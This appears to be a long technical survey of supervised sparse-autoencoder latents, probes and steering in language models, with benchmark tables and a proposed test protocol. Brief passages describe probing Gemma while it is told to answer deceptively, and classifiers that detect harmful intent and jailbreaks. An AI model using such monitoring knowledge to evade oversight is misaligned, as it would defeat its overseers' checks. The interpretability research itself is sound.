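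Another experiment confined vivid colours to two axes and then deleted both. Errors rose by 0.33 for red, 0.16 for lime and 0.31 for cyan, but black, grey and white were unaffected. The method can therefore isolate a concept that takes up a plane.

These results come from the best of 60 training runs in each experiment. Suppression was selective in nearly every run. Deletion varied more, even with repulsion, and Fraser and Wielopolski couldn't find fixed loss-term weights that worked, so they changed the weights during training, using schedules they tuned by watching how the codes moved. The values 0.25 and 0.33, which they call theoretical bounds, are the errors expected if the decoder returns grey or a random colour. Larger errors are possible, since returning cyan for red would give an error of 1.

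The experiment shows more about controlling where a network represents a concept than about creating a new concept. An autoencoder has to represent red to reconstruct colours, with or without labels. A harder test would use a concept that the network doesn't otherwise need.

The four-dimensional autoencoder is also very far from a language model. It has fewer than 300 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2, and all its information has to pass through the four numbers that the anchor term controls. In a language model, the same information could travel through other tokens or around the anchored layer. Fraser and Wielopolski list this as an open problem, along with choosing the layer, labelling abstract concepts and anchoring many concepts at once. They propose later tests on models the size of GPT-2.

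### Fitting a language model to an SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, changed existing language models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to fit SAEs that were already trained. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

output = W₀x + ABx

If W₀ is a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, it contains 5.3 million numbers. At rank 64, A and B together contain about 295,000, and training changes only these.

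Chen and colleagues inserted an SAE after one layer, so that the following layers received the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. They froze the SAE and the original weights, then trained the adapters to make the model's next-token probabilities match those it had produced without the SAE.

Training on 15 million tokens closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in next-token loss that Gemma Scope SAEs had caused. An adapter in only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapters in all the later layers, so much of the repair seems fairly simple. However, predictions got worse on 37% of tokens.

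On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Gemma 2 2B scored 49.3% on its own, 44.2% with the SAE inserted, and 45.8% with both the SAE and the adapters. With the adapters but no SAE, it scored 50.0%. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the adapters alone lowered the score from 70.0% to 68.8%, but they slightly raised it for the largest model. Adapting the model therefore did little general harm, but much of the drop in score from routing its computation through an SAE remained.

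In the Gemma Scope experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's input x stayed the same, so its latents kept the same values. The later layers learned to use x̂ better, but the adapters couldn't add a missing concept to x. With TopK SAEs, which always have the same number of active latents, the researchers also adapted the earlier layers, and this can change what x represents.

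This suggests that people could choose the dictionary first and then adapt the network to it. The adapters' loss doesn't require the dictionary to have come from that network. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They used only dictionaries that an ordinary SAE had learned from the network's own activations. They cite two earlier projects that trained small models and SAEs together, but the dictionaries in those projects were also learned.

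Starting from a chosen dictionary would probably be harder. If the dictionary left out much of what the network uses, x̂ would be a poor substitute for x, and the adapters would have to compensate for a much larger error. The loss also rewards the network only for reproducing its original predictions, so training would need a label term as well to make a latent labelled "false medical claim" track such claims.

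Fraser and Wielopolski choose a direction first and train a network around it, but only for one or two concepts in a tiny model. The closest example in this report at the scale of a language model fixes the list of concepts before training and learns their directions along with the rest of the model.

### A language model with a built-in concept layer

Concept bottleneck models build labelled concepts into the network. The original models were classifiers that first predicted the concepts from the input and then predicted the answer from those concepts alone. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has adapted the idea to text. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* justifies this by arguing that SAEs and probes search for controllable concepts in models that may never have had them.

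Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes by filling in masked tokens. The technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. After the last of the model's 32 layers, a concept module splits the activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the directions of 33,732 supervised latents. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 free latents, and ε is the remainder. The module is much like a guided SAE, except that it trains together with the network.

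To get the labels, Guide Labs extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into a list of concepts and trained a separate model to apply the list to about 11 billion chunks of text. Each label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

where kₜ is the latent's value on token t. A single token with a value of 0.95 is enough to satisfy a positive label. G-SAE, by contrast, pushes its latent up on every token of a toxic text. But ten tokens with values of 0.26 would also give 0.95, so the loss allows the latent to locate the concept precisely without requiring it to.

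Another term penalises covariance between k̂ and û, much like AlignSAE's decorrelation penalty. The next-token loss could also push a supervised latent for sport to carry other information that helps prediction. To limit this leakage, Guide Labs replaced the supervised latents' values with the true labels during part of training.

A final linear layer turns h into a score, called a logit, for each possible token. If W_y is the row of that layer for token y, then

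logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

If the finance latent has a value of 0.5 and its direction's dot product with the row for "stock" is 3, the latent adds exactly 1.5 to the score for "stock".

That calculation would be just as exact for an ordinary SAE on the last layer, provided that the SAE's error stayed in the sum. Because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to h, and the concept module leaves the network's normal output unchanged. Steerling differs in its training. Guide Labs removed ε 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so the network had to learn to predict text from the concepts without it.

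The module also comes after all the layers that do the model's reasoning, so it can show that a finance latent raised the score for "stock" but not how the earlier layers determined that finance was relevant. Guide Labs say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Whether Steerling uses its concepts

A forum post on *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training on labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' main evidence against this is that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from the concept module. When they removed ε from the trained model, its results on several standard tests changed little.

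The 84% includes the free latents, which outnumber the supervised ones three to one and have no chosen meanings, so it doesn't measure how much the model relies on concepts that people selected. The measure also adds up the sizes of contributions and ignores their signs. If the supervised latents add 5 to a score, the free latents subtract 5 and ε adds 1, the concept module is credited with 91%, although the net score comes entirely from ε.

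The supervised latents are good detectors, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.962 on held-out text. Steering is a stronger test of use. Guide Labs took a late checkpoint from the main training run and added a concept's own direction to the model's activations. A language model then scored the resulting text, for 72 randomly chosen concepts:

| Method | Concept present, 0 to 2 | Text quality, 0 to 2 | Harmonic mean |
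|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Concept's direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than a prompt did, but it damaged the text much more. Even after more than a trillion tokens of training with labels, the latents for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero however strongly Guide Labs added their directions. Guide Labs attribute this to the lack of such edits in training.

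They therefore added four short training phases that included the edits. One loss rewarded the latent for becoming active when they added its direction, and another rewarded the model for then writing words associated with the concept. If steering works after such training, the network has learned to respond to the edit, but this isn't independent evidence that it used the concept the same way before the training.

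Suppressing a concept caused a problem like the one with red and cyan. Subtracting the direction for publishing lowered the scores of words like "publisher", but it also raised the scores of unrelated words like "breakpoints", whose rows in the final layer pointed the other way. Guide Labs now subtract a concept's contribution only where it is positive.

### The cost in capability

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much the concept module lowers performance, because the other models also differ in data and design. Guide Labs blame a late fall in Steerling's MMLU score on masking too much of the text during training, and its poor results in mathematics and code on too little of either in the training data.

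The fairer comparison comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the module. They fitted curves to each group's loss as computing power increased, and conclude that the module adds a small offset that doesn't grow with scale. But the curves have different slopes, and the models with the module appear to improve faster. Guide Labs think this is because the fixed list of concepts burdens the smallest models most. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling. Extrapolating to large models is therefore uncertain, and Guide Labs don't report results for an 8-billion-parameter version without the module.

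Forcing everything through concepts had a clearer downside. When Guide Labs removed ε from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They therefore kept ε so that the network could still use information that no latent represents.

Outsiders can test the released model by editing its concepts. But Guide Labs published the model's weights without the training code, so outsiders can't easily retrain it with shuffled labels to see how much the labels contributed.

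### A feature of a different network

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually studies a fixed network, and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a hospital's chatbot internally distinguishes true medical claims from false ones. Retraining the chatbot with labels for false claims might produce a network that makes this distinction, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot that patients have been using makes it.

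Matching the original outputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two networks can give the same answers by different computations. Chen and colleagues found that, with the SAE inserted, their adapted model's activations were slightly closer to the original model's than the unadapted model's were. This is some evidence that the adapters preserved the original computation. But the researchers trained the adapters around an ordinary SAE, and the result may not carry over to adding a new concept, which would deliberately change what the network represents.

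This matters less for a developer who is building a new model anyway. The developer can give a latent the same intended meaning in every training run and train the network to use it. The resulting feature may be a real part of how the new network works, but it isn't evidence that the original network had it.

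## Telling a feature that was found from one that the labels made

When a supervised latent predicts its labels well in a frozen network, it may match a feature the network uses. But it may also match information that the network carries and ignores, or a quirk of the labelled texts. To separate these cases, we can split "this latent represents toxicity" into three claims:

- **Reading:** the latent's value predicts the concept's labels on new inputs.
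- **Writing:** adding its decoder direction to the activation moves the output towards the concept.
- **Use:** removing the latent's contribution on ordinary inputs changes the network's behaviour in the way the concept predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which these come apart. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and returns x:

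h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value of x can be read perfectly from h₁, but the unit's output weight is zero, so changing it doesn't affect the output. The unit h₂ is always zero, so it carries no information about x and the network doesn't rely on it, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2, so it can write to the output. Only h₃ satisfies all three claims.

Supervised latents can resemble h₁. AlignSAE's did without the decorrelation penalty, when they could still identify most relations but were almost useless for steering.

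### What a control task measures

A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. In its main example, part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the control task gives each word one random tag that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tag 17. A probe can learn this only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

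On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its high score on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Suppose a supervised toxicity latent classifies held-out tokens with an accuracy of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.50. We then label every word by coin toss and retrain the SAE in the same way. The new latent scores 0.71 on these random labels, so the selectivity is 0.94 − 0.71 = 0.23. The training method can therefore beat guessing by 0.21 even when the labels are meaningless, though this doesn't prove that the toxicity latent memorised anything.

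*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That seems too strong an inference for a concept like toxicity. A latent can identify much of it by memorising a few dozen swear words, whereas the control requires memorising a random label for every word in the vocabulary. The latent could therefore be very selective even if the activations contained only the identity of the current word.

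Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a learned prompt. It scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. Activations usually carry the word's identity, which determines its random tag, so a high score on random tags partly reflects how easily the word can be identified from the activations.

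### SAEs on networks with random weights

Another control keeps the labels and randomises the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for ordinary SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They tested how well automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE predicted which tokens activated those latents.

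In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. They fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. A random network still passes on information about its input, and an SAE can find describable latents in that information.

In the smallest models, latents from trained networks had noticeably better descriptions than latents from random networks. In later layers, the trained networks' latents also responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how abstract a latent is and how well a description fits it.

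The same control would work for supervised latents. If the toxicity latent in the invented example also scored 0.94 on a randomised copy of the network, the labels and the words could account for its accuracy. If it scored only 0.75 there, the network's training would have made toxicity easier to read from its activations. The control would also identify the latent that memorised swear words, which the word-level control could miss.

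### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured reading and writing separately for the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each latent, they multiplied the decoder direction by the network's final layer and listed the 20 tokens whose scores the direction raised most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

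For the output score, they amplified the latent while the network processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. They calculated

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

with and without the amplification, and took the difference. A high score means that the latent makes the network much more likely to write one of its listed tokens.

In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Latents with two high scores were rare. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the network repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent with an output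 score of 0.81 and an input score of zero could steer the network into writing fluent sentences about hair.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering, though part of the evidence is circular, because one of the success measures counts the same listed tokens that the score uses. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is more independent. It uses a language model to judge whether a text contains the concept, reads well and follows its instructions. These are the scores, out of 2, for Gemma 2 9B:

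| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their selected latents with AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why the rerun scored higher than the published results.

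Supervised latents can have the same gap, because a label loss usually trains only the encoder. But a low output score doesn't rule out good steering, since the score is based only on particular tokens. For example, Guided SAEs steered Llama 3 8B towards Shakespearean style from the first half of the network, and a style doesn't have to show up in any short list of words.

### How a direction can steer a network that never used it

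Steering along a direction can work even if ordinary inputs never vary along it, as long as later layers respond to it. In the three-unit network, h₂ is such a direction. Makelov and colleagues call it dormant, and they call h₁ disconnected because nothing later in the network uses it.

Combining the two gives a direction that appears to read and write, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and copy in the value along v from a run on x = 5. This adds 2 to each of the first two units:

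h = (3, 2, 1), output = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5. But on ordinary inputs it carries x through h₃, which the edit didn't change. The variation in h₁ determined the size of the edit, and the movement in h₂ changed the output.

Removing v doesn't expose the mistake, because the output changes as if the network had relied on v. Subtracting the part of (1, 0, 1) that lies along v leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. It drops because h₂ is now −0.5, a value it never takes in the unedited network. If we set both h₁ and h₂ to zero instead, the output stays at 1. A removal test therefore has to check that the edited activations resemble ordinary ones.

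Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying its value between runs changes the output as intended. In one MLP layer, which processes each token separately, copying the value along the DAS direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Copying the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

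A DAS direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect after the same kind of filtering. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before filtering, which means the model on average favoured the other name, and by 127.5% after. So DAS can also find directions that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in their toy network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer can make v the direction that carries x. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

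In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation, and they offer a more general one. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the effects add up exactly. Copying v changes the output by +4, copying (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, and copying both leaves it unchanged.

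Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the training objective largely determines the size of the excess. A DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews, found just before the output of a small Qwen model, had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. DAS normally rewards ever larger effects. When they trained it to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

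An SAE's reconstruction loss gives some protection against dormant directions. Because h₂ is always zero, a decoder direction that includes it would make the reconstruction worse. If someone searches for a direction that steers strongly and adds it to the dictionary by hand, that direction has no such protection. Comparing its effect with that of copying the whole activation from a suitable input would at least show whether it has a larger effect than an activation the network produces itself.

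### Removing a latent on ordinary inputs

Information can be easy to read from a network and still have no effect on what the network does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image networks trained to count objects. In the final layer, a linear probe could read the count from the image patches that contained objects, but changing those patches had no effect on the answer, apparently because the network had already moved the count to the place from which it answers. In the middle layers, changing the same patches did affect the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

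*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a network that solves sudokus and mazes. Linear probes could read many properties of the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions affected the answers about as much as removing random ones.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the individual latents that best match a probe are also the ones that most affect the model's answer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a probe for truth on its activations. They then ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The top 200 latents in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though about two would be expected by chance.

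Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally many that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and random latents 1%. In repeated runs with different samples, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%. The first group was bound to do well because the researchers chose it partly for its influence on the answer. Comparing the probe's latents with random ones is more useful, and suggests that alignment with a good probe brings some influence on behaviour, but not much.

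The direction of the changes matters as well. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model didn't become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues regard the consistent direction as evidence that the latents cause the output. But if a latent represented whether a statement was true, we might expect removing it to make answers depend less on the facts. A general shift towards "False" could also come from removing a latent that favours the word "True". To support a claim that the model uses a concept, researchers need to say beforehand what removing the concept should do.

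Removing a feature can have no effect even when the network uses it. Suppose two units both carry a concept and the next layer takes the larger value. Removing just one then changes nothing, even though removing both would erase the concept. Makelov and colleagues also mention that backup components may become active only when the usual route fails.

*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) makes the same point and suggests training a new probe after the removal to see whether the concept is still there. In the paper's experiments, removing one direction accounted for the whole loss of accuracy when networks judged whether a string had an odd number of ones. For matching brackets, some layers required more directions.

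Researchers often divide each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation σ before training a probe. The paper warns that they then have to divide the probe's weights by σ before removing its direction from the original activations. Otherwise, they will remove a different direction from the one they tested.

### Concepts that one latent can't hold

Sometimes a latent fails because the concept has the wrong shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask how well the inputs that activate a latent match it. They distinguish three levels:

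- **Detection:** the latent is active on every example of the concept, but may also be active elsewhere.
- **Separation:** it is also inactive on everything else in the data.
- **Approximation:** its active region fits the concept closely even in parts of the activation space that the data don't cover.

A ReLU latent is active wherever w · x + b is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can separate a concept only if such a boundary puts all examples of the concept on one side and everything else on the other. Suppose a network represents temperature along a line and we want a latent for mild weather, between 10 and 20 degrees. A latent that is active above 10 degrees is active for mild weather but also for heatwaves. No single threshold works, however good the labels are. We can separate mild weather by using two latents, one active above 10 degrees and the other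 below 20, and requiring both to be active.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. A TopK latent is less limited because competition from other latents can switch it off, giving it extra boundaries. A single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of 15 concepts, which comprised ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews.

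Separation on a test set can also give false confidence. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues picked the most specific latent for each letter among those active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to respond to a "b" near the start of a word. A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

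Other concepts need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, colours, years and temperatures lay on curves and curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. When an activation was moved gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the model responds to positions along the curve, though it is better evidence that writing to an activation changes the output than that the model uses the curve when nobody intervenes.

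The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained covered each curve with many overlapping latents, although a few latents could have represented it by spanning the space it lies in. On the curve for calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

Whether one supervised latent is enough therefore depends on the task. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a single latent can detect Wednesday, because one flat boundary can separate it from the other days. But no single latent can represent which day it is, because its values lie along a straight line and a circle needs two dimensions.

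Steering has the same problem. Suppose Monday and Tuesday are vectors of length 1, about 51 degrees apart. Adding Tuesday to Monday gives a vector halfway between them and 1.8 times as long as either. Adding more of Tuesday turns the result further towards Tuesday but also makes it longer. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with one latent is often unreliable. Swapping, which subtracts Monday and adds Tuesday, gives the Tuesday vector in this example.

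### A test protocol

Five tests would cover most of the ways in which a supervised latent can mislead.

One test is to retrain the whole SAE on shuffled labels that carry no information about the concept, then compare the scores. What the test rules out depends on how the labels are shuffled. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help another run succeed. Copying is more likely to help at early positions. One control gives every position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For toxicity, one could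 shuffle labels among texts from the same website. If the real latent did no better than one trained on those labels, it might have learned only which websites are hostile.

The test set should use whole templates, words or sources that were kept out of training, because a feature that has only memorised the training words can still score well on new sentences that contain them. Hewitt and Liang's control shows why this works, because a probe can't guess the random label of a word it has never seen. The test set should also include near misses, such as friendly swearing for a toxicity feature, or "getBean" for a feature meant to detect words that start with "b".

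A new probe trained on the free latents alone can test for **leakage** if the texts differ in the concept but not in related concepts. For example, hostile and friendly texts would need to contain the same amount of swearing, because otherwise a clean latent for swearing would count as leakage.

Researchers can test a latent by writing down what should change when it is removed, then subtracting its contribution on ordinary text and comparing the effect with that of removing random latents of similar strength. They also need to check that unrelated behaviour stays the same and that the edited activations remain within their usual range. If nothing changes, they can train a probe on the edited activations to see whether the concept is still present before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

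One way to check a latent learned with labels is to train several ordinary SAEs on the same activations from different random starts and look for latents with a similar decoder direction that are active on the same tokens. Similar benchmark scores aren't enough, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also score well. A match that recurs across these SAEs shows that training can find the feature without labels, though absorption and other mistakes can recur too. Finding no match is weak evidence against the latent, since ordinary SAEs often leave out rare concepts.

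The main experiments published for five of the methods cover these tests unevenly:

| Test | G-SAE | AlignSAE | CB-SAE | Concept-SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on shuffled labels | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Held-out phrasing | New texts only | Yes, 91% correct | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leakage | Partly, accuracy of the next-best latent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
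| Removal on natural inputs | Partly, subtracts a direction at a set strength | Partly, swaps one relation for another | Not reported | Partly, edits scores on misclassified faces | Yes, 33% of answers changed |
| Agreement with unsupervised latents | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Researchers compared most of the methods with an ordinary SAE, but they compared only scores and didn't check whether it learned the same latents. If they kept those SAEs, the agreement test would require training only a few extra random starts. Training on shuffled labels would take one more run of each method.

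## What chosen dictionaries would allow, and what simpler tools already do

A supervised latent could pass all of those tests and still not be worth training. People have proposed five main uses for a dictionary with chosen concepts: monitoring a concept, steering or removing it, keeping the same concepts when the SAE or the network changes, auditing a network against a checklist, and tracing a network's computations through concepts chosen beforehand. All five need labels or a substitute for them. The same labels could train a probe or a steering vector without any dictionary, so a supervised latent has to outperform those simpler tools.

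### Monitoring a named concept

With an ordinary SAE, someone first has to find the right latent. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a toolkit that searches existing descriptions of latents for a concept the user types in. This fails when a description is wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that identified Italian places with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching for Italy would have missed it.

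A supervised latent needs no search, because its position and intended meaning are fixed before training. But the same is true of a probe.

The largest comparison of such tools is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that included it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half of them with the concept. The test texts also included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. These are the average areas under the ROC curve:

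| Method | How it detects the concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Compares the activation with the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Logistic regression on the activations | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
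| Bag of words | Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | Uses the latent that the concept's description came from | 0.695 |

Using labels only to choose a latent closed 90% of the gap between the SAE and the best method. So the dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the detector's description was misleading or too vague. This is a reason to use labels, but not to train a new dictionary with them.

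The bag-of-words score suggests that the test was fairly easy. If counting words works nearly as well as reading the network's activations, most of these concepts must be easy to detect from the words in the text. Wu and colleagues say that this baseline exploits statistical patterns in the writing of the language model that generated the examples.

### Harder tests for probes

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which an SAE might help more. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players or front-page headlines. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

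They then asked whether someone who already had five ordinary classifiers would benefit from adding the SAE classifier. For each dataset, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. When the SAE classifier was available, they chose it for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The SAE classifier also had no average advantage when they trained on as few as two examples, made one class rare or gave some examples the wrong label.

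The SAE classifiers also generalised worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 in French translations of the texts, where it never activated on the equivalent phrase.

An earlier result from Anthropic had slightly favoured SAEs. It used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the SAE's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then had the ordinary probe combine tokens using learned attention weights, and the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

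Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, a concept people would want to monitor. They tested the classifiers on new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmful-looking prompts with harmless instructions attached, such as a request to replace words with synonyms. A linear probe scored about 0.999.

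The best single latents did worse, even after the team continued training the SAE on chat conversations. Combining five or more latents closed most of the gap. The team had expected the reverse, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful concepts should be less able to learn chance patterns in the training data. Partly because of these results, they made SAE research a lower priority.

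Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, thinks the experiment tested something else. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make classifiers generalise better, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily transfer better than one that uses many. I think he is right about what the test shows about dictionaries, but his objection is no reason to replace a probe that works.

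The same gap appears outside language. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares probes with SAE latents on Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. Probes recognised helices with an F1 score of 0.85 and strands with 0.82, while the best single latents scored 0.73 and 0.51. But a probe trained on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the network. The SAE had kept the information but spread it over many latents, a problem that supervised latents are meant to solve.

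In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, but no single latent passed the validation tests for that concept.

### A supervised latent as a probe with an extra job

These comparisons all use ordinary SAEs. A supervised latent should do better because it is trained on the labels, but there is reason to doubt that it will beat a probe. Apart from the TopK step, a G-SAE latent's encoder is itself a linear probe. An ordinary probe is trained to minimize label loss alone, while the G-SAE is trained to minimize the sum of label loss and reconstruction loss. On the training data, the G-SAE's label loss can therefore at best equal the probe's.

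The latent could still do better on new data if reconstruction keeps it from fitting accidental patterns in the labels. This is plausible because other added constraints sometimes help classifiers in this way. However, the published tests of G-SAE don't compare its detectors with probes trained on the same labels.

AlignSAE comes closest to a direct comparison. On its two-step questions, the supervised latents outperformed a probe only in swaps, and even those swaps rarely succeeded.

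A probe also takes less computation to run. In Llama 3 8B, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents needs about 100 million, because it has to compute every latent to find the largest. The SAE still adds only around 1% to the network's own computation, so computation alone wouldn't rule it out.

### Steering a concept

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma ordinary instructions while using each method to steer it towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

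| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
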